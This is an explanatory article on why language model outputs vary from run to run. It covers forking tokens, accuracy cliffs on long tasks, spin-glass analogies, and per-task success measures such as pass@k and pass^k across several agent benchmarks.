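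Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked systematically for sharp steps in GPT-3.5, a model that is now very old. They took one answer to each question, went through it token by token, swapped in every alternative with a probability of at least 5%, and generated 30 continuations from each. On a question about an American actress, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, where the model began to write "Mia Sara". Nearly all continuations from there ended with that wrong name. A statistical test found at least one abrupt change in 27% of the school mathematics problems and 43% of the general-knowledge questions, but none in the coin-flip puzzles. These percentages are rough because each task had only 30 questions.

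In *Blink of an eye*, Li, Karan and Chen (2025) present a theory of such moments, which they call critical windows. An answer may belong to a narrow group A, such as the correct answers, inside a wider group B, such as all answers to the question. If we delete the end of the text and the model finishes it again, the new answer will probably still be in A after a small cut, but could be anything in B after a large enough one. The critical window is the stretch of text in between, where the likely answers narrow from B to A.

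Their main theorem says when a cut has erased the difference between A and B and nothing more. It measures how far two sets of shortened texts differ by their total variation distance, which is 0 if they are statistically identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Suppose the distance between shortened texts from A and from B is at most ε, and the distance between those from B and those from outside B is at least 1 − ε². Then the regenerated answers match the distribution of B to within

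$$\varepsilon\left(1 + \frac{\max(1, W)}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where W is the probability of everything outside B divided by the probability of B. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the window is short. In a toy model of problem solving as a random walk, though, its width depends on how differently good and bad attempts behave at each step, and stays the same however long the text gets.

Li and colleagues cut answers from three small models at regular intervals and generated 100 continuations from each cut. They counted a critical window wherever the chance of reaching the original answer jumped by more than 50 percentage points between neighbouring cuts. On MATH, a set of competition problems, 42.2% of answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a critical window, compared with 30.2% from Phi-3 and 16.6% from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Answers with a critical window were 36 to 46 points less accurate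 than those without one.

There are good reasons to discount these figures somewhat. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, points out that a cut-and-continue test can show a jump merely because the rest of the solution has become short enough to fit the token limit for continuations. In one model, apparent breakthroughs halfway through an answer disappeared when Bulut raised that limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, because the model could then solve the same problems from the first 16 tokens. Bulut also cites a 2026 follow-up by Bigelow and others, which attributes much of the apparent token-by-token volatility to sampling noise. Some answers also have no decisive moment near the cut. Of 148 partial solutions with mixed results after four continuations, 55 still had between three and five successes after eight continuations.

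Many token changes are also harmless. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) finds that about half of all reasoning tokens come after the model's predicted answer has stopped changing. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) examines the ten most uncertain token choices in one long solution by a 32-billion-parameter model. Six came so late that every sampled continuation was correct, and the uncertainty was only about wording.

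The share of answers that depend on a few tokens is still unclear. Per-seed cliffs exist whatever that share is, because they follow from the sampling rule.

### A staircase from sixteen spins

Physicists have found the same combination of sharp steps and a smooth average in spin glasses. In *Step-wise responses in mesoscopic glassy systems*, Yoshino and Rizzo calculated the exact magnetisation of a 16-spin sample with one set of random couplings, using all 65,536 possible spin arrangements. At low temperature, the magnetisation rose in sudden steps separated by flat stretches as they increased the external magnetic field. Samples with other couplings have steps in other places, so Yoshino and Rizzo call the pattern a fingerprint of the sample. The average over many samples was a smooth S-shaped curve.

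The steps arise because a cold sample settles into the state with the lowest energy, and the field lowers each state's energy in proportion to its magnetisation. As the field grows, a more strongly magnetised state eventually has less energy than the current one, and the sample switches to it. If only two states are involved, the step has exactly the shape of p(t), with the field in place of t. Heat rounds off the step within a single magnetic sample, but fixing the seed removes the randomness that would do this, so the step for a single seed is perfectly sharp.

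Yoshino and Rizzo worked out how the staircase changes with the number of spins, N:

| Feature of the staircase | Typical size |
|---|---|
| Height of a step, per spin | Δ/√N |
| Spacing between steps | T_c/(Δ√N) |
| Width of the rounded edge | T/(Δ√N) |

Here Δ measures how much the magnetisation varies between states, T is the temperature, and T_c is the temperature below which the material becomes a glass. With 10,000 times as many spins, the steps are 100 times lower and 100 times closer together. The overall slope (height divided by spacing) and the ratio of width to spacing (T/T_c) don't change. At low temperature, the steps therefore remain distinct even when they are too fine to see.

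The response to a small change in the field, δh, therefore depends on whether N goes to infinity before or after δh goes to zero, which means the two limits do not commute.

If the number of spins N grows first, even a tiny change δh in the field crosses many steps, and the response per unit of field is the slope of the smooth curve. If δh shrinks first, it fits inside a single flat stretch or a single rise. At low temperature, the response is then close to zero in most samples and very large in a fraction of about T/T_c, and adding spins afterwards doesn't change this. Similarly, the average over seeds in the one-token example combines no change for 97.9% of seeds with a complete reversal for the rest.

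The steps can vary widely in size. In *Equilibrium avalanches in spin glasses*, Le Doussal, Müller and Wiese (2012) studied a different spin glass at zero temperature and found that the number of jumps falls in inverse proportion to their size, up to a total magnetisation change of about √N. Jumps of 10 to 100 units are then as common as jumps of 100 to 1,000, so a few large jumps account for most of the change. But √N is still negligible compared with N in a large system, so the magnetisation curve per spin becomes smooth in this model too.

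### One outcome or a sum of many

The smooth curve describes each sample of a large enough magnet, because the magnetisation per spin is self-averaging, but it describes no sample of a 16-spin magnet. For a language model, the corresponding test is whether the quantity of interest is a sum of many nearly independent parts or a single outcome.

A single system's score on 500 tasks changes smoothly if the steps for different tasks fall in different places. Suppose a change to the prompt raises the average score across seeds by 2.1 points, and every task that flips goes from failure to success. A system with one fixed seed will then gain 10 or 11 tasks, give or take 3, which raises its score by 2.1 points, give or take 0.6. Yoshino and Rizzo expect the same of ordinary three-dimensional materials, where separate regions respond independently and so, by the central limit theorem, their sum is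 smooth. A customer who depends on just one of the 500 tasks can still see it switch abruptly from failure to success.

A single choice between possible continuations can decide whether a long answer passes, because the answer's score is not a sum over its tokens.

Task outcomes may also not be independent. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) finds that changing one of the first tokens of a model's reasoning, for example between "Okay", "Let" and "To", causes large differences in accuracy on several mathematics benchmarks. If a server restarts its random number generator from the same seed for every request, every answer begins with the same random draw. Answers to prompts with similar first-token probabilities will then tend to start with the same word, and many tasks could succeed or fail together. This could produce a disastrous seed like the one in the five-task grid, and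 a cliff of several points in a benchmark score.

### Are the steps trivial?

A sceptic can object that we learn nothing about the model from finding a cliff, because a quantity that takes only the values 0 and 1 must jump if it changes at all.

The objection is correct but incomplete. A step alone is not evidence of fragility, and an evaluator who reports only that outcomes flip provides little information. Customers also care about how much changes at the step, whether similar inputs fail too, and whether there is a way to recover from the failure.

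Some jumps are large even without right-or-wrong marking. In one school mathematics problem that Bigelow and colleagues studied, the most likely final answer was either $3,528 or $504, depending on the choice between an opening bracket and the word "by". (Both are wrong; the correct answer is 21.) A bracket that multiplied an invoice total by seven would be a serious fault under any marking scheme, but a jump between two equally good wordings of a letter would not.

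Whether neighbouring inputs fail together depends on what happens after the fork. In the one-token example, a seed with u = 0.7 fails at every t below 0.85, so the failures form a solid block. In a long answer, each rewording can change the text that follows, which may leave failures scattered among successes. Suppose a task fails with 10% of seeds. If failures are independent across rewordings, three rewordings in a row will all fail about once in 1,000 tries, but if failures come in blocks, this can happen as often as one time in ten. Scattered failures are easier to escape by rewording but harder to find in testing, because success with one wording is weak evidence that the next will succeed.

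A customer facing a repeated failure can change the seed if it is fixed, or switch to sampling if they use greedy decoding. In either case, they can also reword the request. Asking the model to check its work is less promising. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies failed solutions that commit early to a mistake. A 20-billion-parameter model reached the right answer in 17.5% of cases when it restarted from the point of the mistake, but in only 6.7% when it kept the mistake and restarted from a later passage of checking or reflection.

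Even a fresh start helps only if the success probability is well above zero. Bulut let two small models restart difficult problems from scratch with increasing token limits. As the limit rose from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, the share of problems that Ministral-3 solved in at least three of four attempts rose from 0% to 79%, while Gemma-4's share stayed between 10% and 12%. Most of those problems required a different model, because Gemma-4's failures on them did not come from a sharp step that another seed would have avoided.

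## Sudden loss of accuracy on long outputs

Averaging over seeds hides per-seed cliffs because the sudden drops in accuracy occur in different places for different seeds. But on some long, repetitive tasks, average accuracy also drops steeply once the output passes a certain length, and the drop is visible in a plot of accuracy against length.

### All-or-nothing marking

Part of the drop comes from how answers are scored. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, so arithmetic tests use exact-match scoring, which gives credit only if every part of the answer is right. If an answer has N parts and the model gets each one right independently with probability p, the whole answer is right with probability p^N. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (Alpay and Alakkad, 2026) compares this with a graded score, the share of parts that are right, which averages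 p at any length. For p = 0.99 and 100 parts, the graded score averages 0.99 and the exact-match score averages 0.37.

The half-accuracy length is the length at which half of the answers are entirely right. For a constant accuracy p per part, it is ln 0.5 / ln p, a special case of a formula derived in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). The length is 69 parts at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999, so a small gain in accuracy per part increases it greatly.

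Exact-match scoring doesn't explain every jump. Alpay and Alakkad gave nine models six questions with two-part answers. Eight models got none fully right, and the ninth got all six. Alpay and Alakkad attribute this gap to the scoring, but even with partial credit, the eight models scored at most 1 out of 6.

The curve p^N also has no real cliff, since each extra part multiplies the score by the same factor. It is harder to tell whether accuracy falls faster than p^N.

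### Nineteen accuracy curves

In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (November 2025, since revised), Hou, Zhou and colleagues measured this sudden loss of accuracy on three tasks. In letter replacement, the model shifts every letter of a string one place along a short alphabet. With a four-letter alphabet, ADBAA becomes BACBB. In integer addition, it adds two numbers of equal length. In the third task, it multiplies Pauli strings, which are sequences of the symbols I, X, Y and Z, each standing for a small matrix used in quantum mechanics. The model multiplies the symbols position by position (X times Y gives iZ, for example) and keeps a running product of the factors 1, −1, i and −i, called the phase.

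The five models, which newer ones have since replaced, had no calculators or code. Each prompt contained ten fresh problems, and there were typically ten prompts, or 100 problems, per length. These are some of the half-accuracy lengths:

| Task | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, alphabet of 13 | 167 | 55 | 21 | 16 | 10 |
| Addition | – | 73 | 344 | 244 | 79 |
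| Pauli strings, phase must be right | – | – | 89 | – | 32 |
| Pauli strings, phase ignored | – | – | 104 | – | 41 |

Across all 19 combinations of task and model, the length ranged from 7 (Gemini 2.5 Flash with a four-letter alphabet) to 344. The models ranked differently on different tasks. Grok 4 handled strings more than three times as long as Claude 4 Sonnet did when replacing letters, but Claude 4 Sonnet handled numbers more than three times as long as Grok 4 did when adding.

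Independent errors at a constant rate β would make the score decay as e^(−βN). The data reject this law on every one of the 19 curves. Hou and colleagues let the error rate grow with length instead:

$$\text{score}(N) = \exp\left(-\beta_0 N \alpha^{N-1}\right)$$

Here β₀ is the basic error rate and α measures how fast errors build up. When α = 1, the formula reduces to the exponential. The fitted values of α are only 1.003 to 1.10, but α is raised to the power N − 1, so even a small excess over 1 has a large effect when N is large. With invented values of β₀ = 0.001 and α = 1.02, the score is 99% at length 10, 49% at length 100 and about 1 in 30,000 at length 200. With α = 1, it would be 82% at length 200.

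Other formulas also fit the data, often better than this one. Of four two-parameter laws, a stretched exponential, exp[−(N/N₀)^γ], fitted best on 14 curves, the formula above on three, and a logistic curve on two. The fourth, which has a quadratic exponent, was never the best fit. The choice of law has little effect on the half-accuracy length, since the four estimates are within 15% of each other on every curve.

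A simple measure of steepness is the increase in output length over which accuracy falls from 80% to 20%. For exponential decay, this increase is always twice the half-accuracy length. On the 19 curves, it ranged from 0.61 to 1.55 times the half-accuracy length, so some of these cliffs are much steeper than others.

A mixture of easy and hard problems can't produce this shape. If each problem had its own constant error rate, the hard ones would fail first and average accuracy would fall more slowly than an exponential. The batches of ten are a more serious concern, because a reply to ten problems of length 100 contains 1,000 positions. A model that received one problem at a time might have a longer half-accuracy length. Hou and colleagues widened their error bars because outcomes within a batch were correlated, but wider error bars don't correct for any effect of the longer reply.

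*Instruction Capacity* (2026) similarly finds that in a word-replacement test, the odds of losing the text altogether grow roughly as its length to the power 3.5, so doubling the length multiplies the odds by about 11. With a constant failure rate, doubling the length would only roughly double the odds while failures are still rare. However, *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) finds that success on Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, decays roughly exponentially with the time humans need. Those puzzles differ widely, and if each kind has its cliff at a different length, the average will fall gradually.

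### What the rejected exponential implies

Hou and colleagues conclude that errors at different steps are not independent, but their result rules out only a constant error rate. Independent errors would give the same steep curve if each step of a long task were harder than each step of a short one.

Dependence of the most obvious kind, in which one mistake leads to more, can't explain the cliff. Under exact-match scoring the first mistake already sinks the answer, so the score depends only on how often the model gets the next part right after a flawless start. (Mistakes in a model's working that it corrects before answering are an exception.)

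Sinha and colleagues separated the two effects by having models keep a running total of numbers from a list and planting errors in the record of earlier turns. Models that answered without reasoning first made more mistakes as the share of planted errors rose, while Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not. Even with a flawless record, the smaller non-reasoning models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. Only this loss after a flawless record can steepen an exact-match curve, and non-reasoning models with more than 200 billion parameters showed little of it at turn 100.

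*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) also finds both effects, but the harm from length levels off early. This is hard to reconcile with an error rate that keeps growing with N, although the tasks differ.

### A spin model of correctness

To interpret their curves, Hou and colleagues borrow the mathematics of a spin glass. They ignore what the answer contains and record only whether each position is right (s_i = +1) or wrong (s_i = −1). Each pattern s of right and wrong positions has an energy and a probability:

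$$E_J[s] = -\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j - h\sum_i s_i, \qquad p_J[s] = \frac{e^{-E_J[s]}}{Z_J}$$

where Z_J makes the probabilities add up to 1. The field h represents the prompt's pull towards right answers. On its own, it makes each position right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2h)), independently of the others. At h = 2.5 that is 0.993, and the half-accuracy length is 103.

The couplings J_ij link every pair of positions. They are random, with mean 0 and standard deviation J₀. A positive coupling favours two positions being right together or wrong together, and a negative one favours one right and one wrong, so an entirely correct answer goes against every negative coupling. Each new position adds one field term but a coupling to every earlier position, so the couplings gain on the field as the answer grows. For weak couplings, the logarithm of the score is approximately

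$$-AN - BN(N-1), \qquad A = \ln\left(1+e^{-2h}\right), \quad B = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(1-\tanh^4 h\right)J_0^2$$

The first term is ordinary exponential decay, and the second grows with the square of the length and produces the cliff. Hou and colleagues also computed the probabilities exactly, by going through all 2^N patterns for 200 sets of couplings and lengths up to 19. With h = 2.5 and J₀ = 0.5, the half-accuracy length fell from 103 to about 9.

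Each set of couplings represents one problem, and p_J is the chance of solving it completely. The measured score is the share of problems solved, which corresponds to the arithmetic mean of p_J over the couplings. The formula above comes from a replica calculation of the quenched average, which is the average of log p_J, so it gives the logarithm of the geometric mean instead. The two means are close if the couplings are weak or if nearly every problem is solved. For two problems with success probabilities of 0.99 and 0.97, both means are 0.98, but for 0.9 and 0.1 the arithmetic mean is 0.5 and the geometric mean is 0.3. In the exact calculations, the arithmetic mean was 0.07 to 0.2 higher than the geometric mean near the half-accuracy length, and using it made that length 10% to 35% longer.

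Hou and colleagues acknowledge the limits of this model. They assume the couplings, basing them only loosely on attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier tokens. The couplings are symmetric, whereas in a language model a later token can't influence an earlier one. Physicists normally give the couplings a variance of J₀²/N, so that they shrink as the system grows, and with that scaling the cliff disappears. The steep fall is therefore an assumption of the model rather than a prediction, and its mechanism remains an open question in the paper.

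### Noise that crosses a threshold

*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, January 2026) offers a rival account that includes a mechanism. It suggests that a language model gives a little attention to irrelevant tokens at each step. The resulting errors add up over the text, and the model picks a wrong token once their total crosses a threshold. Below the threshold, choosing a definite token removes the error, which would explain why accuracy stays near 100% on short tasks.

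They represent the largest error during an answer as an arrow with q independent, normally distributed components, whose typical size grows in proportion to the task's length c. The chance that the arrow stays within the threshold is

$$a = \frac{\gamma\left(\frac{q}{2},\, \frac{q}{2rc^2}\right)}{\Gamma\left(\frac{q}{2}\right)}, \qquad \gamma(x,y)=\int_0^y t^{x-1}e^{-t}\,dt$$

where Γ(x) is the same integral taken to infinity. The parameter r measures the noise relative to the threshold, and q is roughly the number of plausible ways to go wrong. For q = 2 the formula reduces to 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). With r = 0.0001, accuracy is then 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200.

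Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks, including list reversal, the Tower of Hanoi and multiplication, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. They used about 200,000 different prompts. The formula fitted most of the curves well but failed completely for plain addition with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It did fit when they included an explicit addition procedure in the prompt, so they suspect that the model otherwise switches methods as the numbers get longer.

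The good fits support the curve more strongly than they support the mechanism. A formula that assumes the errors are unrelated, so that their total grows with the square root of the length, fits equally well overall. Raju and Netrapalli prefer the first version because its values of q are easier to interpret. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had q = 0.56 on the addition task with a set procedure, and it is unclear what it would mean to have fewer than one way to go wrong.

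The two accounts differ most in the tail. At ten times the half-accuracy length, plain exponential decay gives an accuracy of 0.1%, Raju and Netrapalli's formula with q = 2 gives 0.7%, and the law that Hou and colleagues use gives practically zero on all 19 of their curves. Neither experiment could reliably detect such a difference with 100 to 200 problems per length.

### Always wrong or sometimes wrong

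They also differ on whether asking the same question twice can give different results. In the threshold account, the error depends only on the input, so the model either always solves a given problem or always fails it. Raju and Netrapalli say that temperature has no effect because the model's internal output is deterministic. But that output is deterministic only for a fixed preceding text, and a model that reasons before it answers can sample a different text each time. In the spin model, each problem has its own success probability p_J, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

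Both experiments used new problems throughout, so, as in the five-task grid, 50% accuracy could mean either that half the problems are never solved or that every problem is solved half the time.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, did repeat problems, with 32 attempts at each of 50 sums for every length. On three-digit addition in base 7, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 8% of the problems at the first attempt and 98% within 32 attempts, so nearly all its early failures were of the "sometimes" kind. On base-7 multiplication with seven or more digits, the same model never succeeded. A 14-billion-parameter model started at 14% on six-digit multiplication and reached 84%. If every problem had a 14% chance per attempt, 99% should have succeeded at least once, which suggests that some problems were much harder than others.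 (With only 50 first attempts, that 14% is a rough figure.)

### Splitting the task

Splitting a long task into shorter pieces should improve accuracy if the error rate grows with length. It would not help if errors occurred independently at a constant rate, because the pieces together contain as many steps as the whole. Hou and colleagues tried splitting with Pauli strings, using a separate prompt for each piece and then merging the results.

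With the phase counted, the length at which Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell to 50%, read directly from the data, rose from about 80 with no split to 136 with two pieces and 155 with three. Under an approximate formula in the paper, this length grows in proportion to the number of pieces. The fitted law implies a smaller gain because all the pieces have to be right. For a 50% chance overall, each of two pieces needs an accuracy of 71%, and each of three needs 79%.

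Gemini 2.5 Flash gained less because it made mistakes when splitting problems and merging the pieces. It divided only 76% of the problems correctly into three pieces, and even when every piece was right, it merged them correctly only 76% of the time. When the phase was ignored, merging was no longer a problem, and the model's half-accuracy length rose from 39 to 71 with two pieces and 77 with three.

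Raju and Netrapalli got a similar gain without splitting. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite numbers as polynomials before multiplying them, so that each digit was labeled with its place. Their fitted curves imply that the half-accuracy length rose from about 8 digits to about 17, compared with 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro with the ordinary prompt. They note that a language model can instead write a program for tasks this simple.

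## Success probability task by task

Most systems have some tasks they always solve, some they never solve, and some they solve on some runs but not others. The benchmark score is the mean of p(x) over all tasks, but the spread of p(x) around that mean matters more to anyone who relies on a system for particular tasks.

### Two systems that score 0.9

Suppose system A solves every task with probability 0.9, while system B always solves the same 90% of tasks and never solves the rest. Both score 0.9. If a system has to solve a task five times in a row, A succeeds with probability 0.9^5, or about 0.59, on every task, while B succeeds on 90% of tasks.

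Two measures tell these systems apart:

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p(x_i))^k\right], \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p(x_i)^k$$

Here pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k do, both averaged over tasks. Programmers use pass@k for code generation, where they can test several attempts and keep one that works. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k for work that must be done correctly every time.

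| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (pass@1) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| pass@5 | 0.99999 | 0.90 |
| pass^5 | 0.59 | 0.90 |

A and B are the extreme cases. For any system with an average score m, pass^k lies between m^k, when all tasks are equally hard, and m, when every task is certain to succeed or fail. So raising a benchmark score to the fifth power, a common way to estimate the chance of five successes, gives the lowest possible value. For B it gives 0.59 instead of 0.90.

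Both measures assume fresh randomness at each attempt. If each customer has a different frozen seed, p(x) is instead the share of customers for whom task x succeeds. A would then fail on about a tenth of the tasks for every customer, though which tasks fail would vary by customer. B would fail on the same tasks for all its customers.

### Estimating the two measures

Suppose an evaluator runs a task n times and sees c successes. The standard estimates look at every possible group of k runs among the n, and count the share of groups with at least one success or with nothing but successes:

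$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With 8 successes in 10 runs of a task, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 for that task is 0.22. The evaluator then averages each estimate over the tasks.

The plug-in estimate (c/n)^k, which gives 0.33 here, is too high on average. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that this happens because the curve p^k bends upwards, so lucky runs raise the estimate more than unlucky runs lower it. For a task with p = 0.8 and ten runs, the plug-in estimate of pass^5 averages 0.41, while the true value is 0.33. The estimate from groups averages exactly the true value, although any single estimate can be well off.

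The estimate from groups also has a drawback, because it is zero whenever c is smaller than k. For that reason, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, report the plug-in estimate of pass^20 from 20 attempts per task. A task with 19 successes then counts for 0.36, whereas the estimate from groups would be the share of tasks with 20 successes.

Their benchmark, Thinkingbox, has 507 office tasks such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. An agent talks to a simulated customer, and a program compares the final database with the expected one. (The simulated customer's wording also varies between attempts, so p(x) averages over that too.) Two of the models come close to being real versions of A and B:

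| | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 58.3% | 57.4% |
| Tasks solved in all 20 attempts | 231 | 68 |
| Tasks with mixed results | 129 | 408 |
| Tasks never solved | 147 | 31 |
| pass@20 | 71.0% | 93.9% |
| pass^20, plug-in estimate | 46.9% | 17.6% |
| pass^20, estimate from groups | 45.6% | 13.4% |

The average scores of GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 give a company no reason to choose one over the other. But GPT-6 Astra gave the same result 20 times in a row on three quarters of the tasks, while Kimi-K3 did so on only a fifth. Kimi-K3 looks better if someone can spot a failed attempt and start again from a clean state, which is harder in an office than in a benchmark that resets its database. In 8% of Kimi-K3's failed attempts, the main fault was that it had made a wrong change to the records.

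The average can also rise without the system becoming able to do more. Milletarì and Kundu used Thinkingbox to compare Qwen3.8-27B before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Its pass@1 rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, but pass@5 and pass@20 showed no clear change. The training mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already do sometimes.

The observed success rate rose on 291 tasks, fell on 126 and stayed the same on 90. Only 164 of the changes, in either direction, were larger than a 95% margin of error, so much of this is luck. A customer who relies on a task where the success rate really fell has a worse product, regardless of the average.

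### A steady score from unsteady tasks

Wang's formula for splitting the variance of the marks also explains why a benchmark score can barely move while results on individual tasks keep changing. The variance between tasks is Var[p(x)], and the variance within tasks is the average of p(x)(1 − p(x)). A and B both have a total variance of 0.09, but all of A's variance is within tasks and all of B's is between them.

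Rerunning a benchmark on the same tasks shows only the part within tasks. If tasks succeed or fail independently of one another, the standard deviation of the score from run to run is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{E}_x[p(x)(1-p(x))]}{N}}$$

If a benchmark has 500 tasks, half with success probability p = 0.9 and half with p = 0.1, the average score is 50%. Because p(1 − p) is 0.09 for every task, the score's standard deviation is √(0.09/500), or about 1.3 percentage points. An engineer who saw scores of 49.2%, 51.0% and 50.3% might well call the system stable.

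But no outcome in this system is certain. Each task's result changes between any two runs with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so about 90 of the 500 tasks change. About 45 go from success to failure and 45 the other way, so the changes roughly cancel in the overall score. The variance within tasks equals half the share of tasks that change between two runs, so counting these changes is an easy way to measure it.

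The formula also shows why scores on small benchmarks are unsteady. In 2025, *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* warned about this for mathematics tests with 30 and 40 questions, where one question changes the score by 3.3 or 2.5 points respectively. Published scores at the time were based on anywhere from 1 to 64 answers per question. The paper also tested several small models that developers had trained further with reinforcement learning, and found that their gains on the 30-question test fell within the starting model's spread between seeds.

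Its remedy was to average at least ten runs. This makes the mean much steadier, and it was good advice for ranking models. But ten runs also give an estimate of p(x) for every question, and a developer who publishes only the mean leaves those estimates out.

### Sixty thousand attempts at fixing software

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much coding agents' scores vary from run to run. They used SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs for agents to fix, with automated tests to check each fix. They paired each of three open models, now well behind the best, with each of two scaffolds, the programs that let a model run commands and edit files. They tested each pair at its recommended temperature and at temperature 0. They ran each of these 12 settings ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

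Within a setting, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At the median, the difference between two single runs of the same agent has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so a published gain of two or three points based on one run of each agent may be due to chance alone.

The standard deviation was not lower at temperature 0 in any of the six pairs of settings, since numerical noise and changes in the environment can still alter a run. Retrying also still helped at temperature 0, where Devstral-2 with the R2E-Gym scaffold solved 35.4% of tasks per attempt and about 60% within five attempts.

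Bjarnason and colleagues give fuller figures for two agents at their recommended temperatures. The last three rows here need some explanation:

| | DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym | Devstral-2 with nano-agent |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 34.4% | 63.5% |
| pass@5 | 52.9% | 76.2% |
| pass^5 | 15.5% | 49.1% |
| Mixed results in five attempts | 37.4% | 27.1% |
| Expected standard deviation of score | 1.2–1.4 points | 1.0–1.2 points |
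| Measured standard deviation of score | 1.5 points | 1.1 points |

In five attempts, DeepSWE-preview fails every time on 47.1% of tasks, succeeds every time on 15.5%, and has mixed results on the remaining 37.4%, which is the difference between its pass@5 and pass^5. The difference would be larger if all tasks were equally hard for the agent, with pass@5 at 88% and pass^5 at about 0.5%. If the agent were certain to either solve or fail each task, there would be no difference, and both would be 34.4%.

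That share is enough to estimate the variance within tasks. Writing q for 1 − p, the chance of mixed results in five attempts at a task is

$$1-p^5-q^5 = 5pq\,(1-pq)$$

Since pq is never more than 0.25, the expression in brackets is between 0.75 and 1. An average of 0.374 therefore puts the average of pq between 0.075 and 0.100, out of a total variance of 0.226. So for DeepSWE-preview, chance within tasks accounts for 33% to 44% of the variance, and differences in difficulty account for the rest. The same calculation puts the share due to chance at 23% to 31% for Devstral-2.

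The expected standard deviations in the table follow from these values if the tasks are independent. The measured ones are close to them, given that ten runs determine a standard deviation only to within about a quarter of its value. So these runs show no sign of many tasks failing together, as they do under the disastrous seed in the five-task grid. But these runs did not use a single fixed seed across all tasks, so they can't rule out a disastrous seed in a system that does.

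### Where two runs part

Bjarnason and colleagues also compared runs of the same task token by token. Most pairs diverged within the first 1% of the text. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 only delayed the divergence. The median position of the first different token moved from 5 to 56 for DeepSWE-preview with the nano-agent scaffold, and from 9 to 32 for Qwen3-32B.

In one example at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to change how Django, a toolkit for building websites, handles lists split into pages. Two runs were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one planned to "search" for the relevant code and the other planned to "check" the source. The first run searched a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and succeeded.

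An early difference shifts the probabilities of later tokens and can also change an agent's commands, and so what it reads. But DeepSWE-preview had the same result in all five attempts on about 63% of tasks, even though its texts nearly always diverged early. Most routes must lead to the same result on those tasks, so we can't conclude that the fifth token usually settles the outcome. The position of the first difference is a poor guide to when success becomes likely or unlikely.

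Bjarnason and colleagues expect results to vary more on longer tasks, because small differences have more time to grow. Their experiment doesn't test this. The expectation could also be wrong, since results don't vary on a task so long that an agent always fails.

### Repeats with other agents

Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, found the same mixture of steady score and unsteady tasks in a much smaller test of coding assistants. It has 16 scenarios, each with a relaxed and a rude simulated user, which makes 32 points. They ran GLM-5.1, a mid-range model, five times in the same configuration. Its overall quality index averaged 67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.94. These are the results of the automatic checks:

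| Successes in five runs | Number of points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 15 |

Podivilov and colleagues describe the variation as concentrated in "a small set of unstable points", but 16 of the benchmark's 32 points varied. The index is steady partly because the automatic checks make up only a sixth of it. The rest is scores from another language model that reviews the whole session. Based on the counts in the table, and assuming the points are independent, the pass rate alone should have a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points.

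A mark of 0 or 1 can hide variation too. In *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents operate business software through a web browser and earn partial credit through weighted checkpoints. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model, tried one task about a staff grievance three times from the same starting state and scored 0.000, 0.214 and 0.679. All-or-nothing marking would have given all three attempts a 0.

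On a second task, an expense claim, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70. These cases are illustrative and don't show how common such swings are. Across the benchmark, taking the best of three attempts raised the average partial score of four models by about 8 points.

A third model, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, scored 0.10 on the expense claim all three times. Shi and colleagues suggest that this failure is deterministic. It may be, but a model with an even chance of scoring higher on each run would still have a one in eight chance of not doing so in any of the three.

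### What repeated runs cannot show

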